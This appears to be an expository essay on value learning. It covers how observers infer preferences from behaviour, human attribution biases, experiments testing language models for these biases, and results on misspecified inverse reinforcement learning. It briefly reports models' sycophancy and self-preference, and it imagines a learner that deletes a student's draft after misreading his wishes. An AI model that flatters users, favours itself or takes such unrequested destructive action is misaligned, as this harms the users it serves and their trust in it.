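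A better test of whether something has a goal is to block its usual path and see what it does. William James observed in 1890 that iron filings move towards a magnet as directly as Romeo moves towards Juliet. But if a card is in the way, the filings press against it, while Romeo finds a way round a wall. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees seems to want a warm room, but that goal predicts its behaviour only in ordinary conditions. If someone holds a candle under it, it turns the heating off and the room gets cold.

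Treating a system as an agent can still be useful shorthand, and biologists do it constantly. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* discusses the claim that people find such explanations hard to give up because a story about an agent with an agenda satisfies them so much that they stop looking for a mechanism. The paper adds that expert reasoning about evolution need not have this fault. A value learner also faces a risk that biologists do not, because it acts to satisfy the preferences it infers.

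Suppose the number of deer in a forest returns to about 500 after every winter, mild or harsh. This may be because 500 is the number at which deaths from starvation equal births, but an observer could mistake it for the forest's preference. A system that tried to satisfy that supposed preference would work to keep deer starving at the usual rate. People may have good reasons to protect the forest as it is, but those reasons are their own or concern the interests of the animals in it.

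Financial commentators say that the market wants lower interest rates. Prices respond to what traders want in proportion to their money. If 100 pensioners have £10,000 each in a market and one fund has £9 million, a learner that treats prices as the market's preference gives the fund nine times as much weight as all the pensioners together. If the learner is already serving the pensioners as individuals, it also counts them twice. When a market falls, an observer who infers intentions too readily may even look for someone who wanted it to fall. *Intention Seekers* reports that people who tend to read intention into ambiguous events also endorse conspiracy theories more readily.

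Institutions are harder cases, because the people in them do have goals and often pursue a shared one. Even so, the institution may have no consistent preference for a learner to find. Suppose three members of a committee rank three plans:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

The committee prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. No reward function can produce this circular ranking. A learner that treats the committee as a single actor will infer that it chooses erratically and lower its estimate of β, even though every member is consistent. The plan the committee adopts may depend on which pair it votes on first.

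Some companies would easily pass James's test. If a carmaker loses one supplier, it finds another, and an observer who assumes it wants to make cars will predict this. But predicting a company by its goals doesn't settle whether satisfying them is good for anyone. A chess program also works around obstacles, and few people think it is better off for winning. The same question arises about animals, and an observer who is too strict may ignore a creature that really does want something. For a company, the designer can at least decide whose instructions the system should follow, so the system doesn't have to infer what the company wants from everything the company does, including its accidents.

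## Whether language models show the same biases

A language model may make sensible choices itself and still misread the people it serves. A value learner needs to know what the person typing to it wants, but most experiments have asked models what they would do themselves or why a character in a story acted as he did.

### How a bias gets into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and it may pick up the shortcuts in human reasoning along with the language, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *CogBias*. But what people write is a skewed sample of what they think. Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, point out that stories tend to mention a goal when it matters to the outcome, which often implies that someone achieved it. A model could therefore learn to expect success more strongly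 than the writers do.

Developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers. This passes on the raters' own habits and can add faults that the original training text did not contain. Huang and colleagues attribute sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, to this stage. They also cite evidence that training a model to follow instructions strengthens some cognitive biases.

To separate the two routes, a researcher would have to test the same model before and after it learned from ratings. Most experiments use finished models, so they can show that a bias is present but not where it came from.

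### Correspondence bias: blame, luck and invented money

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including correspondence bias under its older name, the fundamental attribution error. Each test described a controversial action at work, with the model as the person who did it in one version and as an observer in the other. Both versions offered the same explanations, some based on character and others on circumstances. A model scored 1 if it attributed its own action to circumstances and the other person's to character, and 0 if its answer did not depend on its role. GPT-4o scored 0.18, well below its 0.60 for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate.

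This score measures inconsistency between the two roles, not neglect of the situation. A model that attributed an action to character in both roles would score 0, even if circumstances had forced it.

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave models one-sentence outcomes, such as a woman failing her programming class, and four possible explanations. They scored the answers as

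d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

where each *p* is the probability the model gives to that explanation. A model that gives low effort 0.4, low ability 0.2, a difficult task 0.3 and bad luck 0.1 has a score of 0.2, which means it leans slightly towards causes inside the person.

The study mainly compared how models explain the successes and failures of different social groups, but it also compared three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The two smaller models tended to attribute outcomes to luck and difficulty, especially failures. The largest tended to attribute them to effort and ability, more so for failures than for successes.

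This shift is toward correspondence bias, but it is not necessarily an error. Nobody can tell from one sentence why the woman failed, and Raj and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer to compare with. The prompts include no outside pressure that a model could neglect, so the result looks more like a prior belief that people cause their own outcomes. The three models also come from different releases (3.2, 3.1 and 3.3), so they may differ in more than size.

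Stories can make the pressure explicit. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) includes one in which a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general does not know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows, and orders a soldier, who also knows, to hit that building. Models rated each man's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high. The October 2026 benchmark contains 7,639 such questions, and the researchers tested 32 models on it. Two psychology experts supplied the answers, and the researchers kept only the questions on which both agreed.

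The models only partly agreed with the experts, although larger models agreed more. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to detect five things that people consider when judging blame: whether a person meant to act, acted freely, foresaw the harm, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. The classifiers could detect some of these. When the researchers shifted the activity in the corresponding direction, the models' judgements changed as theories of human blame predict.

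Models therefore seem to consider at least some of what a good observer should. It is harder to tell whether they give pressure enough weight, because a model that agreed perfectly with the two experts would also share any bias the experts have. A model could also rightly excuse the soldier and still be wrong about whether he wanted to fire, because judging blame is different from inferring preference.

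The experiment closest to correspondence bias in preferences involves two invented currencies. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that Tenits and Tanas were worth exactly the same, and that people preferred

- 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas
- 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas
- 111 Tenits to 109 Tanas
- 413 Tenits to 407 Tanas.

In all four choices people took the larger amount, so the choices don't show that they like Tenits. Even someone who valued a Tana 1 per cent more than a Tenit would have chosen the same way each time. The situation, here the amounts on offer, fully explains the behaviour.

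The models then chose between a guaranteed sum and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. They took the guaranteed sum more often when it was in the currency people had chosen. The difference was 0.72 standard deviations over 400 runs, and the currencies were swapped in half of the runs. The effect was about as large as in a companion experiment where people gave up money to get their favourite currency, and so really had revealed a preference. The effect shrank when following people's choices would cost the model money.

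This was a test of the models' own choices, but Yechiam and Tarabeih also read GPT-4o's explanations. In every run, it had inferred that people preferred the currency they chose. The prompt invited this mistake by stating that people "tend to treat them differently" and "were found to prefer" the larger sums, so this is not a clear case of inferring a disposition from behaviour that the situation explains. A person who read the prompt might also conclude that Tenits were more popular. A fairer test would use wording such as "people took 12 Tenits when the alternative was 11 Tanas" and include a group of human participants for comparison.

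Models sometimes err in the opposite direction when they interpret social media posts. In *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026) had models classify posts written during disasters. One post, sent during a wildfire, gave a link for anyone whose horses needed shelter. Llama 3, prompted to think step by step, classified the post as a request for help. When the researchers had it describe the writer's goal first, it correctly classified the post as an offer of help.

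The researchers also asked Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma whether personal or situational causes mattered more for working out a writer's intention. All three underrated personal causes. Their answers show how they view the task, not how they read any one post. In the wildfire example, the model may have reacted only to the word "need". Still, it misjudged what a real person wanted, and that mistake is more relevant to a value learner than a score for blame.

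### Guessing what others know and think

Malberg and colleagues also tested a bias very close to the curse of knowledge, though they classed it as hindsight bias. They gave a model independent evaluators' descriptions of some quantity and asked it to guess the figure the evaluators had estimated. In one version they also gave it the true figure, which the evaluators did not know. This resembles the experiment in which business students who knew companies' earnings guessed what uninformed students had predicted.

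All 20 models' guesses moved towards the truth. Their scores averaged 0.33 and ranged from 0.12 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while random answers scored 0.01. The score compares how far the two guesses lie from a reference point. If that point was the true figure, which seems the natural choice, a score of 0.33 means that knowing the truth moved the guess about a third of the way towards it. That is similar to the 0.30 for the cola drinkers who were offered no prize for accuracy.

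The scores showed no clear trend with model size. Among the Llama models, they were 0.12, 0.34, 0.36, 0.23 and 0.32 from smallest to largest. The smallest model failed to choose any option in a third of the battery's tests, so its low score is not a sign of skill. Some movement towards the truth is reasonable, because competent evaluators tend to be roughly right. Unlike the business students' test, this one used fictional evaluators, so it cannot show how much movement was too much.

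Suzgun and colleagues tested a more direct failure in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). A user states a false belief, and the model has to say whether the user holds it. Models often failed to acknowledge that the user held the belief, although they were much better at recognizing a third person's false beliefs. A model that has learned to correct mistakes may be answering a question about the facts instead of one about the user. A value learner that does this will still misread people, as the flatmate did when he forgot that the woman had not seen him swap the cupboards.

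Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* that models pair their own names with pleasant words and their rivals' names with unpleasant ones. This is evidence of self-preference, but it does not show projection, which would mean that a model expects others to share its knowledge or tastes.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested a model for false consensus. The model stated a preference many times and estimated each time how many others shared it. Bose compared these estimates with the share of the model's own runs that had given the same answer. The estimates were 3.8 to 18.5 points too low, whereas false consensus would be expected to make them too high.

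Bose treats this result as an artefact. Repeated runs of one model are far more alike than people are, so the true share of runs choosing an answer was often close to 100 per cent, but the model gave estimates suited to a human population. The usual test in humans compares people who chose differently, so it also fails if nearly all the runs choose the same way.

A better test would be Krueger and Clement's comparison with national survey figures, which works with a single respondent. The researcher would have to choose questions whose survey results are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

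Language models can also give too much weight to a small group. Yechiam and Tarabeih told models about an experiment in which people had either avoided or sought out bets that could lose money, then had the models choose among the same bets. The models' choices followed the people's choices just as closely when the experiment had 43 participants as when it had 10,583. If a value learner did the same, a few dozen early users would shape its estimate of everyone's preferences as much as ten thousand would.

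### Finished gazebos

"The boy was running" implies that he ran, but "the carpenter was building a gazebo" does not imply that he built one. In a January 2026 study, Ma and Miyao used this difference to test seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models to reason like a strict logician, without common-sense assumptions, and to answer true, false or unknown.

In 94 to 100 per cent of cases like the gazebo, six of the seven models answered that the person had completed the task. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 53 per cent. When the sentence added an event that prevented completion, such as a storm destroying the gazebo's frame before the roof was on, the models still answered that the person had completed the task in 46 to 75 per cent of cases. They did worse with verbs for making things, such as "build", than with verbs for reaching a place, such as "cross".

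Ma and Miyao call this a teleological bias, but it differs from promiscuous teleology. Someone who says that rocks are pointy to keep animals off has invented a goal, whereas the carpenter did have a goal and the model wrongly assumed that he achieved it. The gazebo error is closer to Gilbert and Malone's inflated categorization, in which an observer's expectations change what she thinks the actor did. For example, if a user's connection drops while she is cancelling a subscription, a system that records the cancellation as complete may interpret her next payment as a change of mind.

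The researchers took the correct answers from linguistic theory and collected no human judgements, so people might make the same assumption about the gazebo. Larger models did much better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model always assumed completion, while the 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered "unknown" in 91 per cent of cases.

Warning the model about interruptions worked less well. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B to imagine three ways the action might have been interrupted stopped it from inferring that a gazebo someone was building had been finished. But it also stopped the model from inferring that a boy who was running had run, and accuracy on sentences of this second kind fell from 98 per cent to zero.

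The anthropomorphism test in the 2024 battery measured whether a model trusts a statement more when it comes from a human than from a machine, so it did not test for promiscuous teleology. Researchers could test for that by asking models to explain unfamiliar rocks, accidents and habits in their own words. A multiple-choice test could miss the bias, because its answer options would suggest accident as an explanation.

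### Expecting people to be rational

To infer a goal from an action, an observer also needs some idea of how well people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues tested what language models assume about this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024). They had GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, two Llama 3 models and Claude 3 Opus predict people's choices between gambles, and compared the predictions with a large set of real choices. The models predicted that people would choose the option with the highest average payoff more often than people really did.

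The researchers then compared what models and people infer about someone from that person's choices, and found close agreement. People also tend to assume that others act rationally when they interpret their behaviour. On these tasks, the models resembled people interpreting choices more than people making them. This might satisfy a designer who wants to reproduce human inferences faithfully, but it should not satisfy one who wants to know what people value.

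Expecting people to be more rational than they are means setting β too high in the formula for noisy choice. A system that does this will infer too much from a careless click.

Later experiments have looked more at what models choose than at what they expect people to do, with mixed results. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite studies in which models choosing between lotteries give too much weight to small probabilities, as people do. Bose, however, found no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. This effect is people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. Information about past spending changes people's decisions by about 35 percentage points, but it changed the model's by less than 2 points in every condition.

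If a model used its own choices to predict people's, it would predict that they abandon failing projects, as it does itself. Its tendency to predict that people will act rationally would then be a form of egocentric projection. This is only a conjecture, but researchers could test it by checking whether a model's predictions about people are least accurate where its choices differ most from theirs.

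### Models that have read the experiments

Language models are trained on textbooks that describe the classic experiments in detail. A model that shows a bias may be repeating a famous result. It may also avoid the bias because its training text calls the usual answer a mistake, then make that mistake in an unfamiliar case.

Bose designed a benchmark to separate these possibilities. Each experiment appeared in its textbook form and in a version with the same structure but invented content. The prompt named the experiment in half the runs and presented an ordinary task in the other half.

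The clearest results came from Solomon Asch's experiment on conformity. A person has to say which of three lines matches another in length, after several people working for the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of real participants go along with the group. The models read the group's answers as text before giving their own, and went along with the group at these rates (in per cent):

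| Model | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Altered, unnamed | Altered, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 39.2 |

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the right answer and then gave the group's answer instead, so it had not misjudged the lines. It may have recognized the experiment and behaved as a participant is supposed to, or it may have taken the experiment's name as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. Bose suggests testing this by giving a task the wrong name. If a model that is judging lines then behaves as though it were in a different experiment, it is following the name.

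Adding one sentence about personality to the prompt changed the results again. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as cooperative and keen on group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46 per cent of textbook trials but only 4 per cent of altered ones. The textbook version alone would have suggested a human-like bias, but that bias almost disappeared when the materials changed. The same sentence raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity to 97 per cent on the textbook version and 86 per cent on the altered one, so that model's conformity depended much less on familiar content.

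Anchoring, unlike some other effects, did not depend on whether the prompt named it. gpt-oss-120B showed no anchoring when it knew the answer and almost total anchoring when the question was about an invented quantity. With an invented quantity, the anchor is the only information available, so using it may be reasonable. Altering a task can therefore introduce a new problem by removing knowledge that people in the original experiment had.

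A model can also pick up a bias from a paper it reads while answering. Yechiam and Tarabeih showed GPT-4o the abstracts of studies on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. With no abstract, the model's choices implied a weight of 1.09 for losses. The weight was 1.79 after an abstract reporting a value of almost two, and 1.04 after one reporting hardly any effect. However, the prompt told the model to use only the information provided, so it may have been following instructions.

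A short line of text can reverse a result, even if it contains no paper or experiment name. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o on the public website favoured its own name over Gemini's on 98 per cent of items. Through the interface for programmers, where it apparently had no information about which model it was, the figure was 53 per cent. This rose to 94 per cent when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, and fell below 1 per cent when they told it that it was Gemini. Most researchers test models through this interface, so their results may not hold for the public product.

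The order of the options also affects which one a model picks. On opinion questions, the three models that Huang and colleagues tested picked the first option 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with the 37 per cent expected by chance. Malberg and colleagues reversed the options in half of their tests to guard against this.

These problems affect the evidence on all four biases. The invented currencies avoid familiar content, but the wording suggests the answer. The blame benchmark includes stories modelled on classic research, and Yu and colleagues added others adapted from Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. A model may have seen some of those posts too. A convincing test of correspondence bias would need an unfamiliar story, no mention of psychology, and a pressure whose strength the experimenter knows.

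### From the tested models to current ones

Most of these results come from models that were old by the end of 2026. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and the Llama 3 models date from 2024, and gpt-oss-120B from 2025. The strongest public models in December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4) are far more capable. The October 2026 benchmark covers 9 closed and 23 open models, but it measures agreement about blame, not the four biases.

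Model size affects these biases in different ways. Larger models were much less likely to assume that an unfinished gazebo was finished, so current models may rarely make that mistake. But larger Llama models attributed more of people's failures to the people themselves, and larger models agreed more closely with human experts about blame. More capable models may avoid errors of logic but attribute causes and blame more as people do, including in biased ways.

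Only a few of the experiments concern the person using the model. Salemi and colleagues had models interpret what the writers of real posts intended, and Suzgun and colleagues asked models about users' own beliefs. Neither study tested whether a model can distinguish a user's preference from the pressure on her.

Such a test would not be hard to build. A researcher could give a model the shift records of two workers who accept the same number of overtime requests, along with messages showing that one worker's manager threatens dismissal while the other's asks politely. The researcher would then ask the model which worker to offer the next extra shift. If it picks both workers equally often, its choices don't take the threat into account.

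## Whether to copy human attributions, correct them or model the observer

Suppose a designer runs the experiment with the two workers and finds that her model ignores the threat of dismissal. If human raters ignore it too, the model is reproducing their judgement, and she has to decide whether she wants that. She could keep human attributions as the target, correct the part of the inference that people get wrong, or treat the raters' reports as biased evidence and work backwards from them to what the worker wants.

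### The case for copying

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone does not fix a person's goals, offers a reason to copy human attributions. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, he argues that a motive is an interpretation that an observer puts on behaviour. Even someone who knew the whole algorithm by which a person acts could not deduce what she wanted and how rational she was. Yet people mostly agree about each other's motives, which Armstrong explains by saying that they share a mental module for interpreting others. Someone who applies it to herself gets roughly the answer that other people would give. So in ordinary circumstances there is an approximate answer to what people want, and it can be found by using the module.

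The same module also leads us to see motives in the wind, the stars and the stock market. Armstrong regards these as false alarms from a detector that works well on people. If we weakened it, we would attribute fewer motives to the weather but miss more of people's actual motives.

This trade-off is unavoidable only if the observer can do nothing but adjust the detector's sensitivity. Another comment under *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* suggests that people stop treating natural processes as agents once they understand the mechanism. Someone who learns what causes storms stops attributing motives to them without becoming any worse at understanding her neighbours.

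A commenter called steve2152 doubted that a special module is necessary, and suggested that people could learn "motivation" the way they learn the word "doorknob", by working out what a few clear cases have in common. Even an alien with very different drives could form the concept from labelled examples, such as a person in a normal state of mind who says she wants to do something and so is probably motivated to do it. The commenter compared this to a new factory worker whose colleague keeps announcing that a machine is "flooping" and then whacks it. The newcomer gradually learns that flooping goes with a certain noise, a loose belt and a gear out of place, though in some cases neither of them could say whether the machine is flooping.

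Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, even if the category is vague, whereas goals are interpretations. Two very different interpretations of an agent can be equally valid, and we can't use physical facts to choose between them.

The impossibility result and the commenter's argument can both be right, because the result concerns unlabelled behaviour. A label such as "she wants to take a walk" is somebody's attribution, so it supplies the outside assumption that the result shows is needed. The commenter has shown how a machine could acquire human attributions without a built-in module, but the machine would still be copying them. If the people who write the labels underestimate how much pressure affects behaviour, the machine will learn to apply "likes overtime" to workers who dare not refuse it, and more labels from the same people won't correct this.

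### What an error could mean

In *Dehumanisation errors*, a follow-up from September 2020, Armstrong responds to the objection that it seems odd to call human attributions mistaken if they partly define what a motive is. He argues that people's interpretations agree closely enough to define a rough universal method for inferring preferences from behaviour, and that an error is a departure from this method. One such error is seeing groups one doesn't belong to as more united and better organized than they are.

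We can use this definition to identify an eccentric observer's mistakes, but not a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Most American adults show correspondence bias. If common judgement were the only standard, the careful minority who avoid this bias would be counted as wrong.

Another way to check an attribution is to see whether it predicts what the person does when the situation changes. A system that inferred that the reluctant worker liked overtime would wrongly predict that the worker would keep doing it after the union agreement removed the pressure. This check cannot rule out the perverse account of the tea drinker, in which she always picks what she likes least, because that account predicts her choices as well as the ordinary one does.

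A second check on an inferred goal is what the actor reports after learning the relevant facts, when she has nothing to fear from answering. The tea drinker can rule out a misreading by saying that she likes tea, provided the observer believes her. A third check is to compare observers. If raters who would refuse night shifts think a nurse works them because she loves them, and raters who would accept them think she needs the money, at least one group has misread her. Agreement between the groups is less informative, since both may have overlooked the same thing.

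Copying human attributions has two advantages on these checks. No sensible rater would propose the perverse account, and most people allow for accidents better than the standard noisy-choice formula does. But a machine that copies people also inherits all four biases.

### Correcting the faulty term

A designer who wants to keep the advantages of human judgement can try to correct only the part of the formula that people get wrong. Each correction requires knowledge that the biased observer lacked or failed to use.

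| Bias | Repair | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence bias | Set *s* to the real strength of the pressure | How many people would do the same under that pressure |
| Egocentric projection | Base P(b \| s) on what the actor could know | What the actor saw, read or heard |
| False consensus | Replace the prior with records of many people's choices | What people choose, and how much they differ |
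| Promiscuous teleology | Add "no goal" to the hypothesis space | How often accident, habit or chance produces the same behaviour |

False consensus is probably the easiest bias to correct, since many services already have the necessary records. Beliefs are harder to determine, but a system can try to infer them together with the goal. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites several methods that do this for people who misunderstand how the world works. The strength of a pressure is often the hardest to measure, because that requires counting how many people give in to it. Where the figures exist, the designer could also give them to the raters. In the investment experiment by Scopelliti and colleagues, a table that did the subtraction was enough to remove the bias.

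Some scientists recommend a rule to avoid seeing minds where there are none, which Rushing (2024) makes precise in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*. Under this rule, behaviour is evidence of a mental ability only if the system also has some theoretical feature that justifies the inference. The rule would stop an observer from attributing a grudge to a triangle on a screen, but it could also make her overlook mental abilities in an animal whose nervous system she doesn't yet understand.

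Lowering β, which amounts to trusting the data less, can't correct every bias because it weakens evidence without changing its direction. The system that was 93 per cent sure the reluctant worker liked overtime would still be 88 per cent sure if it halved β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects to lowering β for whole scenarios in which people tend to be biased, because this discounts the answers of those who avoided the bias. The paper adjusts β for each response instead.

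### How much a small mistake matters

Even a careful repair leaves some error in the model of the person. The two results of Hong and colleagues about such errors, one alarming and one reassuring, are both inequalities. Write θ\* for the numbers that define a person's true reward function, and θ̃ for the numbers the learner infers. When actions vary continuously, then for any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any ε > 0, there is a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε in every state, for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, and yet

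‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² > ½ · (largest squared distance between any two possible reward functions)

The reassuring result needs the smoothness condition, which Hong and colleagues call strong log-concavity and whose strength a constant *c* > 0 measures. Under this condition,

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the assumed model predicts the person's actions, averaged over the states she visits.

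They also bounded D for someone who plans well from false beliefs about what her actions will do. If there are *A* possible actions, rewards never exceed *R*, and she values a reward one step later at γ times its present worth, then D is at most 2*AR*Δ/(1 − γ)², where Δ is the largest gap between her beliefs and the assumed ones. With four actions, *R* = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 800Δ, so a gap of only 0.01 allows a D of up to 8. But a model that guessed among four actions at random would never have a D above 1.4, so the bound, though true, is useless in this case.

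The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players handled gravity badly and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect piloting misjudged where the players were trying to land. The error shrank as the researchers made the assumed model more like the way people really played, and nothing suggested that a small flaw in the model could cause a very large error. However, the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad.

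Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which differences between the person and the model do no harm, given unlimited data. They found that a learner that assumes noisy choice will identify the best course of action if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, regardless of the other details of her mistakes. But the woman whose flatmate swapped the cupboards does not meet this condition, because she wants chocolate but opens the wrong door 90 per cent of the time.

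If the learner must also rank every other course of action correctly, it can be wrong only about β, because a wrong β just rescales the inferred rewards. A learner that assumes perfect choice has no margin for error. A wrong β still matters when there is only one observation, as on the first morning at the office door.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the error instead of asking only whether there was one. On their scale, the distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all courses of action identically and 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite order. They proved that:

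- For any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including noisy choice, a difference in behaviour of any size, however small, can hide an error arbitrarily close to 1.
- If the learner is wrong by any amount about how heavily the person discounts the future, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible, except in worlds where actions make no difference.
- The same limit applies if it is wrong by any amount about how actions lead to outcomes.

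The first result is less serious than it sounds. A man who prefers the left door by 0.01 units takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and a man who prefers the right door by the same amount takes the left door 49.75 per cent of the time. They rank the doors in opposite order but behave almost identically, and neither loses much if a machine confuses them.

The discounting result depends on reward functions in which large rewards and penalties cancel. Suppose that entering a room earns a reward of 900 and leaving it one step later brings a penalty of 1,000. The total is zero for someone who values the next step at 90 per cent of the present one, but −10 for someone who values it at 91 per cent. Few people have preferences like this, and Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions might restore a guarantee. However, the designer would have to be sure that she had not excluded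 the true one.

They also criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring error by squared distance. By that measure, a reward function with tiny values is close to its exact opposite, even though a machine that maximized one would minimize the other. The criticism is fair, and it leaves the designer without a general guarantee that a better model will give a better answer. It usually does in practice, but she has to test this in the cases she cares about. She should worry less about β than about what people believe their actions will do. Observers misjudge those beliefs when they project their own knowledge onto others.

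### Treating the rater as a witness

A rater may have seen things that the machine did not, such as the worker's face when his manager asked him to stay. To use her judgement without adopting her bias, a system needs a model with two levels. Let *a* be everything the rater saw, *j* her verdict on the actor's goal, and *k* a description of her bias. Then

P(g | j, s) ∝ P(g) · Σ_a P(a | g, s) · P(j | a, s, k)

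The first factor inside the sum describes how the actor's goal produces what the rater sees, and the second describes how the rater reaches a verdict from what she sees. If the machine has seen everything the rater saw, her verdict adds no information about the goal, because in this model the verdict depends on the goal only through *a*.

For the overtime worker, the calculation is short. His log-odds of accepting are *s* + *d*. A rater who overlooks a share *k* of the pressure subtracts only (1 − k)*s*, so she reports

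j = d + k·s

With *d* = −1, *s* = 3 and *k* = ½, she reports +0.5. A system that knows *k* and *s* can subtract *ks* = 1.5 from her report and recover *d* = −1.

One way to find *k* is to assign workers to managers at random, so that workers under strong pressure like overtime as much, on average, as workers under none. If raters still score workers under a pressure of 3 as liking it 1.5 more than workers under none, *k* must be a half. Without such a test, the impossibility result applies to the raters' reports too, because a biased rater can give a reluctant worker the same score that an unbiased rater gives a keen one. Suppose the system knows only that *k* lies between a seventh and a half, the rough range for the executives and admissions staff. If a worker under a pressure of 3 is rated +0.5, his actual liking for overtime could be anywhere from +0.07 to −1. The system should then suspect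 that he doesn't want the shifts, and find out more before offering them.

False consensus is easier to model because raters can state their own tastes. The rater who likes hot food, for example, put the user's preference at +0.33 after five mild dinners. A system that knows her taste and the weight she gives it can recover the −1 that she observed. But the calculation triples any error in her estimate, so if she misstates it by 0.1, the recovered figure is off by 0.3.

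No model of a rater can recover information that the rater has discarded. A flatmate whose L is 0.5 gives the same verdict whichever cupboard the woman opens, so the verdict carries no information about which one she opened. Similarly, if a rater says that every broken vase was broken deliberately, her verdicts can't be used to tell deliberate breakages from accidents.

### Learning the bias from data

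Human biases are numerous and hard to specify by hand, so researchers have tried to learn them from data. This work has studied biased actors rather than biased observers, but it is the best available test of whether biases can be learned. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) starts with a student who allows two weeks for a paper, takes longer and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that attributes this to a preference for short-term rewards may conclude that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he can do it again.

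The researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, as well as perfect planners, each with and without random noise. These people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. A neural network learned how they planned from 8,000 examples. One version of the method first studied 7,000 cases in which it knew the goals, then inferred the goals in the other 1,000. A second version knew no goals but began by imitating a perfect planner, then adjusted its planner and its guesses about the rewards together. The researchers measured how much of the available reward a machine would earn by acting on what each learner had inferred:

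| How the learner treats people's planning | Reward earned, averaged over all simulated people (%) |
|---|---|
| Assumes it is perfect | 67.0 |
| Assumes noisy choice | 79.7 |
| Learns it from cases with known goals | 89.5 |
| Learns it, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4 |
| Learns it with no starting point | 2.6 |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. Without an assumption about how well people plan, the network found combinations of planner and reward that fitted the behaviour but were useless for inferring what anyone wanted.

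Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed, because the network planned imprecisely. When the simulated person planned perfectly, a learner with an exact planning program earned 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network trained on known goals. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their averages are more favourable to learning, since the exact program earned only 71.9 per cent across all the simulated people. Precise planning helps a great deal when the assumed model of the person is about right, and much less otherwise.

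In a later interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Shah said he had come to see noisy choice as a reasonable model, since it gives every action some probability and gives better actions a higher probability. He agreed that a machine using this model would infer that a person's systematic mistake was something the person wanted.

More recent methods have mostly learned narrower biases. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, inferred which objects a driver tends to overlook. They used traffic scenes recorded on real roads, but the drivers were simulated. About twelve minutes of driving per driver was enough to recover the biases. In a simpler grid world, they recovered a tendency to ignore ice or traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large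 that drivers mostly attended to parked cars whatever their bias.

Banerjee and colleagues also applied standard inverse reinforcement learning to the behaviour of a driver who overlooked ice. The algorithm attributed his route to a liking for ice, but still could not reproduce it. A designer can tell from that failure that something other than preference influenced his driving. But the researchers assumed they already knew what the drivers wanted, which a value learner has to find out.

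A designer could apply the same idea to raters by creating cases with known goals. She might give volunteers private instructions, film them carrying these out under various pressures, and ask raters what each volunteer was trying to do. Comparing the answers with the instructions would reveal the raters' biases. This would be harder for lasting preferences, which nobody can assign by instruction.

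### Averaging over many judges

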